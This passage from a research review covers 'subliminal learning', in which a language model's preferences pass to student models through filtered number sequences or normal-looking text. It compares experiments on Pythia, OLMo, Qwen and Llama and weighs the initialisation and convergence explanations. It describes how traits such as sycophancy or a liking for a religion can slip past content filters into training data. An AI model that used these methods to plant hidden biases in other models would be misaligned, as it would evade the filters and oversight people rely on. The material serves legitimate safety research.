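The prompts in this experiment contained the kind of claim that triggers sycophancy. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can pass from one model to another through text that lacks its most obvious words, but not that sycophancy would pass through unrelated text.

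Madl then tested whether the transfer of a token preference would depend on a shared base model if the preference could not pass through the vocabulary. He gave the models an extra output head with fixed random weights and trained the students only on that head's outputs. With each of 16 random heads, the student with the teacher's base acquired more of the preference than a student with a different base. The final probabilities were low, at 0.048 with the shared base and 0.016 with a different one.

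### Adding noise to the weights

Hadley and Gultepe argue that accidental features of the weights link preferences to numbers. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and a different model could learn that association too. If the link is accidental, by contrast, it could come from random initialisation or from the way a network packs many features into limited space. To test this, they added random noise to many of a model's weight matrices before making both the teacher and the student from the altered model:

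$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma\,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ was 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama. They reasoned that noise should weaken learned associations and strengthen accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

This supports an accidental link, but the noise could also have increased transfer in another way. For example, it might have made the models' output numbers less certain, so that a system prompt changed more of them. Hadley and Gultepe say the experiment does not establish that noise is the cause in unaltered models.

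They also say that their account explains why teacher and student must have the same initial weights. Their experiment does not test this, because they always gave the teacher and student the same noise. Giving the two different noise would test it. Their argument also applies only if the relevant structure does not emerge from training on similar data. Madl's vocabulary neighbours do emerge that way, so the argument does not cover them. If the structure is accidental, a shared base model would preserve it. A shared random seed might not preserve it through separate pretraining runs, since copies of larger image classifiers that shared only their initial random weights ended in different loss basins.

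### Whether low-rank adapters create the effect

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. They found that the effect weakened again at high ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. The Qwen student that named the wolf about half the time at rank 32 did so only 12.9% of the time when they tested it with an empty system prompt.

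They traced this dependence by switching the LoRA corrections on and off at particular tokens. Applying them only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect, while applying them everywhere else restored little. The corrections that mattered were in the feed-forward layers of the first half of the network. For ranks below 64, the largest single component of each correction matrix alone reproduced most of the effect, which fits the idea that the student mainly learns one direction.

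The fall at high ranks may have come from the training settings. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, LoRA's multiplier $\alpha/r$ is one eighth as large at rank 64 as at rank 8, so the best learning rate can change with rank. When experimenters later tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in Qwen2.5-7B, low ranks no longer failed. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with 10,000 examples but transmitted animal preferences with many more. Full fine-tuning came close to LoRA only as the data approached a million examples. New examples helped more than repeating old ones, perhaps because they contained new divergence tokens.

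Transfer occurred without LoRA in Tang and colleagues' work on Pythia-160M and in Madl's main token experiments. Blank and colleagues found no transfer from prompted teachers under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. But when they used steered teachers and 100,000 number sequences for each steering vector, fully fine-tuned students did acquire traits such as talking like a pirate, though less strongly than with LoRA. LoRA therefore makes transfer easier to obtain from small datasets, but transfer does not require it.

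### Shared weights or a shared vocabulary

Madl found full transfer to RedPajama, while Blank and colleagues found none between different sizes of Qwen2.5, although both cases involve models with the same tokeniser and different weights. The difference is probably due to the training data. Madl trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for nearly the whole vocabulary, including the favoured token's close neighbours. Blank and colleagues trained the Qwen students only on sampled numbers, so a preference for cats could reach them only through whatever connects those numbers to cats inside the network.

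The steering-vector and noise experiments suggest that this connection depends on the particular base model. A pattern that any student could pick up, such as how often each number appears, would not depend on it. Token preferences taught through full probabilities depend instead on a shared vocabulary, or a translation between vocabularies, and on output rows with similar neighbours.

None of the tests of steering vectors, added noise or the extra output head compared two base models that differed only in their random initial weights. Their evidence for a shared start therefore concerns the pretrained weights. It does not show how much of the connection between numbers and cats comes from the initial weights and how much from pretraining.

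## Transfer between language models with different starting weights

Tang and colleagues compared base models that differ mainly in their random initial weights, and others that differ in data order, training text, size or architecture. Some transfer occurred in every condition, so transfer does not require a match in any of these properties. It is less clear how much a match helps, and the evidence differs between the two model families they tested.

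### The models and the training

Most of the experiments use Pythia-160M and its relatives. The three data-seed variants have the same initial weights as Pythia-160M but a different data order. The researchers also trained their own replacements, which keep the data order and change the initial weights. The ordinary PolyPythia seeds differ from Pythia-160M in both. The second family, DataDecide OLMo, consists of models with about a billion weights, each trained on one of three text collections (Dolma 1.7, DCLM-baseline or C4). DataDecide models with the same seed have the same initial weights even if their training text differs.

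These models only continue text and cannot follow instructions, so the researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning a base model on 50 openings such as "My favorite animal is the", always completed with the same animal. The teacher then continued lists of random three-digit numbers, and students trained on 10,000 of the completions that passed a format filter. Each student's score is the average probability it gives to the animal's name after 50 new openings. Each student's control trained the same way on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference.

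The effect was specific to the animal the teacher preferred. In two cases where transfer between different models was large enough to check, the preference for dogs rose by 3.3 and 4.2 percentage points, while the preference for any of the nine other animals rose by no more than 0.1 points.

### Counting the students that beat every control

Most combinations of teacher and training settings give little transfer between different models, so an average over all of them could hide a real effect in a few. For each pair of base models and each animal, Tang and colleagues therefore find the highest score that any control student reached under any settings, and count how many students of the biased teachers scored higher. If the controls reach 0.9%, 1.1% and 1.4% under three settings, a student must score above 1.4% to be counted, even if its own control reached only 0.9%.

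Some students will pass the bar by luck. To find out how many, the researchers grouped the runs that had the same pair of models and the same student settings, with one control in each group. They then picked a random run in each group to count as the control, recalculated the bar, and counted the passing students again, repeating this 20,000 times. If the teacher's preference made no difference, the real count would be similar to the shuffled counts. If it did, a shuffle would often label a high-scoring student as a control, which would raise the bar and lower the count.

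In the table, the chance level is the count that only 5% of shuffles exceeded. Gains are in percentage points over each student's own control and include only the students that passed the bar.

| Teacher and student | Exceedances (share of runs) | Chance level | Median gain | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 5,806 (97%) | 258 | 35.3 | 60.6 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
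| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 5,730 (47%) | 383 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 957 (16%) | 264 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 5,010 (19%) | 586 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 907 (86%) | 62 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different text | 785 (37%) | 101 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
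| OLMo: different initial weights, same text | 501 (48%) | 61 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 767 (37%) | 101 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 1,703 (18%) | 401 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 774 (14%) | 229 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

In every row, none of the 20,000 shuffles reached the real count. Transfer through numbers therefore does not require a shared base model or shared random initial weights. Transfer occurred even in the last two rows, where the models had different shapes and so could not have shared initial weights. Preferences for trees and colours also passed between different models.

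This result is compatible with Cloud and colleagues' failures to find transfer between unrelated models. They had far fewer runs, and about four in five of the Pythia students here also missed the threshold when neither initial weights nor data order matched.

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long student training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The controls got worse by a similar amount without acquiring the preference, so this damage alone does not explain the effect, and transfer was already detectable after much shorter training. But the larger Pythia gains may not be typical of usable students. In OLMo-1B, the training barely affected the prediction of ordinary text.

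### Why the medians are not average effects

The median gain of 35.3 points for Pythia students that shared their teacher's base model covers nearly all of those students, while the median of 0.8 points for unmatched pairs covers only the best-scoring fifth. About half of all same-model students therefore gained at least 35 points, but only about one in ten students from unmatched pairs passed the bar and gained at least 0.8 points.

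The threshold also varies from pair to pair, which can reverse a comparison between pairs. Suppose four students in one pair gain 1, 2, 3 and 10 points, and only the last passes a high threshold. In another pair, four students gain 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, and all pass a low one. The median gain among students that pass is 10 for the first pair and 5.5 for the second, but the average gain across all four students is 4 for the first and 5.5 for the second.

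Something similar seems to have happened with data order. For Pythia models with different initial weights, the median is higher with the same data order (1.9) than with different orders (0.8). But when Tang and colleagues compared these conditions using all the runs, matched by student settings, they found no significant difference in average gain. Pairs with a shared data order did slightly worse on two other measures: the gain relative to the student's original probability and the chance of beating a student from the other condition.

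In the matched comparison, transfer was stronger between Pythia models with the same initial weights and different data orders than between models with different initial weights, whether or not the latter shared a data order. This is the most direct evidence that a common random initialisation strengthens transfer between language models. However, Pythia-160M and its three data-seed variants all start from the same randomly drawn weights, and another draw might give a larger or smaller advantage.

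The OLMo figures show no such advantage. When the training text differed, 37% of students passed the threshold whether or not the initial weights matched, and the median gain was 2.1 points with matching weights and 2.5 without. When the text was the same but the initial weights differed, 48% passed and the median gain was 3.4 points. These medians are also conditional, and they cover only one animal, the elephant, which untrained OLMo students already named with a probability of 2% to 3.5%.

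The Pythia and OLMo results are compatible because the Pythia models that share initial weights were trained on the same text in different orders, while the OLMo models that share initial weights were trained on different text. Shared initial weights may help only while similar training keeps the two models on similar paths. A comparison of OLMo models trained from the same initial weights on the same text in different orders would test this, but the experiment included no such models.

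### Repeating the training does not reproduce the model

The gap between the first two Pythia rows is much larger than the gap between any others. Tang and colleagues have evidence that this isn't because sharing a data order matters a great deal once the initial weights match. They reran Pythia-160M with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training code as the original, and the main difference was the hardware. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models that share initial weights but not data order.

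Training two models with the same recipe is therefore not enough to produce the full same-model effect, which seems to require final weights that are identical or much closer than two separate runs produce. This fits Frankle and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, where copies of the larger networks that shared only their initial weights usually ended in different loss basins.

Small changes to the training recipe can also affect how well a model transmits preferences to its own copies. Another rerun used a newer version of the code, which lowered the learning rate on a different schedule and made its sum over the run about 6% higher. Same-model transfer improved far less over pretraining for this model than for the others.

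### The error in the released PolyPythia models

The weight-seed models, which the researchers had to replace, trained from Pythia-160M's own initial weights, apparently because of a reset at the start of the run. The evidence is in the rows of each finished model's input matrix for tokens that never occur in the training text. Training shrinks these rows without changing their direction. In all three models, the final rows point in almost exactly the same direction as they did after the reset at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997.

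Transfer between these models and Pythia-160M was much weaker than same-model transfer, although the models should have been nearly interchangeable with Pythia-160M if they had its initial weights and data order. The likely reason is that Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. The first gradient seems to have come from the new random weights, and the reset did not clear those averages. The models' first saved updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's. By the end of training, the models were about as far from Pythia-160M as the data-seed variants are.

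A study that treats the weight-seed models as having different initial weights would misreport transfer between models with the same initialisation as transfer between models with different ones. The data-seed variants also do not have the same data orders as the ordinary seeds with the same numbers, contrary to their description. Data-seed 1 and ordinary seed 1 differ in both data order and initial weights.

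The error does not affect comparisons among the ordinary PolyPythia seeds. Tang and colleagues confirmed that seeds 1 to 3 of the 160M model have different initial weights. But each ordinary seed also changes the data order, so experiments that use only these models, at any size, cannot separate the effect of initial weights from the effect of data order.

Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among their 50 training runs, the 410M models with seeds 3 and 4. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. If transfer between 410M models turned out to be concentrated in these two, unstable training would be at least as plausible an explanation as the initial weights.

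### Students that learn from full probabilities

The same researchers tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities. To make a teacher, they fine-tuned a base model on roughly 8,000 synthetic documents about other subjects that mention in passing how much people love bears. The control students learned from a teacher fine-tuned on similar documents that didn't mention animals. A filter excluded any text that named an animal or used words associated with one.

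Every student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not it shared its teacher's initial weights and data order. Students that were copies of the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. In a wider test, the preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. These included Pythia models of different sizes, Pythia paired with AMD's OLMo-1B, and Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student learned more from a teacher made from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base model. In five of those 13, the teacher made from the other model had the weaker preference for bears.

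A shared start therefore brought no clear benefit with soft labels, perhaps because they include the teacher's probability for the word "bear" at every position. To test this explanation, the researchers limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and then removed 43 tokens that spell animal names. Almost no transfer remained from a Pythia-160M teacher to a Pythia-410M student, but some remained between two copies of Pythia-160M.

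Transfer between different models thus seems to depend mostly on the animal's name and closely related tokens, much as in Madl's experiments with single tokens. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model seems to learn something more, though this could still include words such as "cub", which were not among the 43 tokens. The main experiment also used a different loss from this test, so the name may matter less there.

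### Good teachers and good students

Swapping which base model is the teacher and which is the student can greatly change how much transfers, even when the two models have the same size and architecture. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed the preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

Tang and colleagues studied this asymmetry with checkpoints from a single pretraining run. They took 13 checkpoints between steps 75,000 and 143,000, used each as the base for both teachers and students, and tested all 169 combinations with number sequences. The gain from teacher checkpoint $i$ to student checkpoint $j$ was close to a product,

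$$T_{ij} \approx s_i\, r_j,$$

where $s_i$ is how well checkpoint $i$ transmits the preference and $r_j$ is how well checkpoint $j$ acquires it. With a correction for checkpoints that are close together in training, this formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in 13 such grids, and 90% to 97% for combinations left out of the fit. The two abilities can come apart. For example, numbers from teachers at step 85,000 had more effect on later checkpoints than on copies of the same checkpoint.

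If a similar formula holds between separately trained models, comparing same-model and cross-model transfer can mislead. Suppose model A transmits at 0.8 and acquires at 0.3, while model B transmits at 0.2 and acquires at 0.9. Multiplying the rates gives transfer of 0.24 from A to A and 0.18 from B to B, but 0.72 from A to B and 0.06 from B to A. A researcher who tested only B to A would conclude that the preference does not cross between models, although shared weights have no role in this example. The formula has support only within single pretraining runs, so it remains a possible explanation for failures between model families.

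The checkpoints also show that identical weights do not guarantee strong transfer. When the teacher and student started from the same early checkpoint, the teacher learned its preference almost perfectly, yet transfer through numbers was weak. Transfer rose sharply only late in pretraining, at a time that varied from model to model. This is consistent with the gradient theorem, which guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not a minimum effect. Whatever makes the effect strong must develop during pretraining, since the random initial weights were there from the beginning.

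With soft labels, the rise came much earlier. Teachers could transmit the preference from step 2,000, but students could not acquire much of it before about step 4,000. In all 33 grids, a teacher from step 2,000 influenced later students, while later teachers had almost no effect on a student from step 2,000. The soft-label teachers had learned their preferences from different material, so the loss function may not explain the earlier rise.

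### How often each number appears

A signal that passes between unrelated models cannot depend entirely on one model's weights. It might simply be how often each number appears in the teacher's data. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's completions. They took completions from the original base model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. This removed any connection between a number and the prompt, or between one number and the next.

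Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, the synthetic sequences produced 40% to 92% of the gain from the teacher's own sequences. In four OLMo-1B models, they produced 5% to 36%. Transfer depends on which numbers are common. When the researchers reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons.

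Cloud and colleagues reached a different conclusion with GPT-4.1 nano, where shuffling numbers among the teacher's responses greatly reduced transfer. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the Pythia teachers learned their preference. Their training examples ended right after the animal's name, which seems to have taught them to stop early. The teachers in this test wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per completion on average, so their data had little order for shuffling to disrupt.

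The synthetic completions were also longer, with about ten numbers each, so the student saw more draws from the same frequencies. Cutting them to one number lowered the share of transfer they reproduced from 62% to 29% for the dog preference in Pythia-160M. For teachers that wrote longer completions, even the full-length synthetic data reproduced only 11% of the transfer at the final checkpoint. Frequencies therefore carry part of the signal, but probably less than the range of 40% to 92% suggests. The students in these tests came from the teacher's own base model or from another checkpoint of the same run, so it is still unknown whether frequencies explain transfer between models with different initial weights.

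### A Llama student of a Qwen teacher

Larger chat models also show strong transfer between copies of the same model and weak transfer between models from different companies. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write a million number sequences, a hundred times as many as Cloud and colleagues used. They then trained two students on these sequences. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The student built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

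Each setting had only one run, although a smaller test with 200,000 sequences and two runs per student gave the same gap. The researchers compared the Llama student with the untrained model rather than with a student trained on neutral numbers, so some of its small rise may not come from the teacher's preference. The Pythia and OLMo results are more convincing because of their controls, even though the models are smaller.

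Earlier tests between model families may have found no transfer partly because they used too little data, since more unique examples also strengthen transfer within Qwen. Poorly chosen training settings may have contributed too. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for kangaroos did not pass between copies of Qwen, but it did when Feng and colleagues used rank-1 LoRA with a tuned learning rate. A preference for leopards still did not pass reliably.

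### Transfer through ordinary text

Transfer between model families seems to be easier when the training data is ordinary language. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that a liking for a religion, a country, a city or a politician passed between families through filtered, normal-looking answers. Draganov and colleagues found the same kind of transfer.

Aden-Ali and colleagues found that a preference can cross between families even when the teacher writes none of the text. Their method, as Feng and colleagues describe it, starts with an existing dataset in which each question $p$ has a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. The teacher $\pi$ scores each pair of answers by how much a system prompt $s$, such as one that expresses a love of owls, shifts it towards the preferred answer:

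$$w = \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p)\big]$$

If the system prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 3 and that of the rejected answer by 1, the score is 2. The student then learns to favour the preferred answers in the highest-scoring pairs. The teacher influences the student only through the selection of these pairs. The selection may reflect associations specific to the teacher, but it can also include many answers with weak associations that other models share.

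Separately trained models should learn many of the same word associations, such as the link between "reverence" and religion, because words appear in similar contexts in any large collection of English text. Very few three-digit numbers have such associations, and researchers can list and remove the best-known ones, as Cloud and colleagues did with 666. Ordinary text is harder to filter, because a preference can affect the choice of subject, tone and vocabulary without any single sentence referring to it.

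Feng and colleagues found traces of this in a released dataset designed to pass on a liking for Catholicism. Although the filter had removed references to the religion, about one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". They had another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, recheck a sample of the answers using the original instructions. It rejected about half of those with such words and 2% of the rest. When the researchers generated new data from the same teacher and filtered it with Gemini, students trained at LoRA rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often.

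This suggests that the original data influenced students partly through its meaning, which any model trained on similar text could pick up without sharing the teacher's starting weights. Gemini may have missed other traces, so the remaining transfer does not show that the text also carried a signal unrelated to its meaning. Each setting was also run only once.

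## What each view predicts about passing features between models

Models that have little in common can pass preferences to one another through numbers, though usually only weakly. This result can fit both the view that starting weights matter and the view that capable models converge, because each view has a strong and a weak version.

The initialisation view has a strong version, in which a trait passes only if teacher and student start from the same base model, and a weak version, in which more similar starting weights make transfer stronger. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* supports the strong version by treating the number-writing teacher as essentially a random network. Deep random networks do not preserve meaning from input to output, so only a student with very similar weights could recover the teacher's preference from the numbers. This would explain why shuffling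 a teacher's numbers destroyed the signal in some experiments. The argument fits less well with the synthetic sequences that Tang and colleagues made, which kept only the frequency of each number and still passed on part of a preference.

In the strong version of the convergence view, capable models share one geometry, with the same distances and angles in rotated coordinates. In the weak version, they share it only up to a map that has to be learned from examples and may stretch some directions more than others. Neither version covers training one model on another's outputs. The strong version yields a prediction about traits only with the added assumption that a trait's effect on unrelated outputs is part of the shared geometry. Under that assumption, any capable student should learn as much from the teacher's numbers as a copy of the teacher would. The weak version predicts only that a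 feature of one model will work in another once the map is available.

### Predictions for five kinds of pair

The first three columns cover a preference passed through number sequences, and the last covers a feature that researchers move from one model to another.

| Teacher and student | Same base model is necessary | Closer start strengthens transfer | One shared geometry | Geometry shared up to a map |
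|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Transfer: borne out | Strongest transfer: borne out | Transfer: borne out | No map needed: borne out |
| Same random weights, other data | No transfer: contradicted | More than with different random weights: borne out in Pythia, contradicted in OLMo | As much as with the same base: contradicted | Map works: untested |
| Different random weights, same data | No transfer: contradicted | Less than with the same base: borne out | As much as with the same base: contradicted | Map works: borne out in image models |
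| Another family | No transfer: contradicted | Less than with the same base: borne out | As much as with the same base: contradicted | Map works: borne out, with losses |
| Different weights, matched behaviour | No transfer: untested | More than without matching: untested | As much as with the same base: untested | Map works: untested |

Pairs with the same base model can't be used to distinguish between the views, because all of them predict transfer there. The claim that a shared base model is necessary fails in the second, third and fourth rows. The looser claim that only the random initial weights have to match is consistent with the second row but fails in the third and fourth.

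The weak initialisation view fits the results on numbers best, though OLMo results for a single animal count against it. More seriously, the view does not extend to soft labels, where students that were copies of the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

Pythia-160M may be too weak for the convergence hypothesis to cover, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B are far more capable and still showed a large gap between same-model and cross-model transfer. Feng and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues also found some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen, but Tang and colleagues describe those cases as few and modest. Still, the added assumption may be wrong rather than the convergence hypothesis itself.

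Cloud and colleagues tried behavioural matching with digit classifiers, but the last row is still untested for language models. A straightforward test would be to train one of the other Pythia seeds to reproduce the original Pythia-160M's probabilities on number sequences, and then distil it from an owl-loving teacher made from the original. A control student would skip the matching stage.

### From shared owls to shared numbers

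The assumption that convergence needs is easy to overlook, because a tempting argument seems to do without it:

1. Teacher and student represent owls alike.
2. The teacher's liking for owls shifts the numbers it writes.
3. The link between owls and numbers is the same in both models.

A student that learns the shifted numbers should therefore come to like owls. Evidence for convergence supports the first premise, at least in the sense that both models place owls near hawks and far from lorries. The experiments within one model support the second premise, which concerns only the teacher. The third premise does not follow from the first.

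Suppose two models have identical similarities among animals and among numbers. The direction for "owl" has an inner product of 0.1 with the output row for "087" in the teacher, but −0.1 in the student. Pushing the teacher five units along its owl direction raises the logit of "087" by 0.5, which makes that number about 1.65 times as likely relative to a token whose logit did not change. The same push in the student makes it about 0.61 times as likely. Training the student to write "087" more often would then move it away from owls, even though comparing nearest neighbours would show no difference between the two models.

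*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes a model of representations that shows where such differences come from:

$$f(x) = A\,\big(Z(x) \odot M(x)\big) + \eta$$

$Z(x)$ lists the attributes of an input and is the same for every model. $M(x)$ gives the weight a model puts on each attribute, $A$ holds one direction per attribute, and $\eta$ is error. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The inner product of two representations is a sum over the attributes they share, plus a sum over pairs of different attributes whose directions overlap, plus error. An owl and a hawk share many attributes, so the first sum dominates and models give similar inner products. An owl and the number 087 share almost none, so their inner product depends mostly on $A$ and $\eta$, which differ from model to model.

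If converged models literally shared one geometry, they would share the inner product between owls and 087, so the strong version of convergence would supply the third premise. But it would also cast doubt on the second. In the idealised account by Huh and colleagues, the inner product of two items depends only on how often they occur together. If owls and 087 coincide no more often than chance, their inner product in every converged model is just the constant, because $\log 1 = 0$. Full convergence would therefore remove accidental links, and only real associations, such as the one between cats and the number nine, could still carry a trait.

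### What a shared vocabulary supplies

Some links between words do recur across models, and part of the reason lies in the output vocabulary. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, measured them in 23 language models from five families. For each word $t$ they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, then or later in the text:

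$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the word's row in the output matrix, with small adjustments for the final normalisation, and $J$ is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the model's final activations.

The researchers compared the angles between these directions for 1,456 words that are single tokens in all five families. In late layers, CKA, corrected for small samples, averaged 0.78 between models from different families. It was 0.64 for the output rows alone and 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. When they gave the inner layers random weights but kept the trained output matrix, it was 0.57. Much of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on trained inner layers, because models trained on similar text give related words similar output rows.

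This helps explain why preferences pass between models more easily through soft labels than through number sequences, in which no neighbour of "owl" appears.

The pattern of side effects is less similar between models than the angles suggest. Murphy and Brostow pushed pairs of models towards the same word, using each model's own direction, and compared how the probabilities of other words changed. The rank correlation between two models was only about 0.45. These were ordinary words, many with real associations, so agreement about owls and arbitrary three-digit numbers is probably lower still. Blank and colleagues tested the third premise more directly with steering, and found that a model's own direction for a trait helped it predict trait-biased text less reliably when the text came from a model outside its family.

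### Coordinates made from common examples

If models share relations but not coordinates, one way to connect them is to describe every input by its relations. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, chose a set of inputs as anchors and replaced each vector $e_x$ with its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors:

$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\big)$$

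Suppose one network represents an owl as (1, 0), a lorry as (0, 1) and a hawk as (0.8, 0.6). A second network has the same vectors rotated by 90 degrees, so the hawk becomes (−0.6, 0.8). If we instead describe the hawk by its similarity to two anchors, the owl and the lorry, it is (0.8, 0.6) in both networks.

They tested this on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. With 300 anchors, the average cosine between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86.

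Relative coordinates also make it possible to join the first half of one network to the second half of another without further training, which is called zero-shot stitching. For image autoencoders trained from different seeds, the average reconstruction error after joining was 8.2, compared with 2.8 for the intact networks. With ordinary coordinates, joining raised the error from 1.6 to 100.6. Networks with different architectures were harder to join. On ImageNet, the joined classifiers had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) between 31% and 62%, while the intact ones scored between 73% and 82%.

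This method doesn't fit a map between the networks, but both networks have to process the same anchors, or anchors that someone has matched by hand. The second half must also have already learned to use relative coordinates. The losses after joining the halves show that angles agree only approximately, and less closely between architectures than between seeds.

### Translation without matched texts

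In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, without using any matched examples. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from one model's space into another's, using a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. One part of the loss pushes translated vectors to resemble real ones so closely that a second network cannot tell them apart. Another penalises vectors for not returning to their starting point after translation there and back, and a third preserves the inner products between vectors.

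The researchers tested each translated vector by finding the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space. That nearest vector belonged to the right text 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. The idea behind this, which they call the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that models share enough structure for someone to learn the map between them without matched pairs.

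The map is hard to fit. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million source vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000, even with a million vectors from the target model each time. Removing either the inner-product term or the round-trip requirement reduced accuracy to zero. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. The maps were also less accurate on data unlike their training data. On medical records, accuracy between models built on different pretrained networks ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to and from CLIP, which learned partly from images, it ranged from almost zero to 72%.

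Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, hardly needed a translator between them. Comparing their raw vectors picked out the right text at least 99% of the time, whereas the same comparison almost never succeeded for other pairs. All three are built on BERT, an older language model from Google. If they started from the same pretrained copy of BERT, as seems likely, they illustrate the initialisation view's correct claim that models with a common base share coordinates, so no map between them has to be learned.

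### Steering directions moved by a fitted map

Translating an embedding shows that two models encode similar information. Moving a steering vector is a harder test, because the vector has to change the second model's behaviour. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) moved steering vectors between models in the same family. Vectors that changed the language of Gemma 2 2B's answers also worked in the 9-billion-parameter version after a linear map. Bello, Das and colleagues (*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, 2025) also used small models to steer larger ones. Sadeghi and Becker (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026) cite this work and a 2025 paper by Oozeer and colleagues as showing that affine maps and autoencoders can move steering vectors between models of different sizes and families.

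Sadeghi and Becker measured how much survives the move between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They ran 12,800 neutral texts through each pair of models and fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

A steering vector $\delta$ is a difference between two activation vectors, so the constant $b$ cancels and the second model receives $M\delta$. They also moved probes, which are directions used to detect whether a text has some property. A probe scores activations instead of changing them, so moving it to the second model requires the transpose of the map fitted from the second model to the first.

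The properties were truthfulness and positive sentiment, which gave 12 combinations of property, source and target. Moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe ranks a true answer above a false one 97% of the time and the moved probe does so 90% of the time, the moved probe keeps $0.40/0.47$, or 85%. Moved steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the moved probe in 11 of the 12.

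This fits the distinction between the first and third premises, since models seem more alike in how a property can be recognised than in what steering towards it does. The evidence is only suggestive, because nine combinations were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, and probe scores were near their ceiling, which makes losses look small. On a scale that spreads out high scores, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in nine combinations. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted texts about the two properties less well than neutral text.

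Murphy and Brostow used a more restricted map, a rotation. They fitted one for each pair of language models on 6,000 matched words, then tested it on 300 others. They compared the side effects of a rotated vector with those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word. In middle layers the rank correlation was 0.78, which is 92% of the 0.85 reached by the best linear map, which can also stretch the space. A linear map fitted to the output rows alone reached 0.68. The vocabulary therefore accounts for a good part of what passes, but the inner layers add to it.

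A rotation even connected language models to image classifiers that had never seen text. Once the rotation had been fitted on nearly 600 class names, a language model's vector for a new class raised that class's score in the image classifier in all 437 pairs of models. The effect was about 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vector. Such results support the strong version of convergence better than the disputed CKA results do, because they involve effects on outputs. But making a model more likely to produce the word "owl" is different from giving it a liking for owls. A student distilled on numbers also receives only the teacher's tokens, with no rotation, whereas the studies that fitted a rotation or a linear map had internal vectors from both models.

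A fitted map would still allow a direct test of the third premise. Researchers could use it to move the vector that makes Qwen prefer cats into Llama, then check whether Llama now prefers cats and whether it better predicts the numbers generated by the cat-preferring Qwen. If Llama came to prefer cats but predicted the numbers no better, that would mean the models share the preference but not its link to numbers.

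### Whether transfer grows with capability

If models become more alike as they improve, transfer between unrelated models should grow with their capability, which the initialisation view does not predict. Larger models may simply be better teachers and students, though, so a rise in cross-model transfer would not be enough evidence for convergence. The gap between cross-model transfer and transfer between copies of one model would also have to close.

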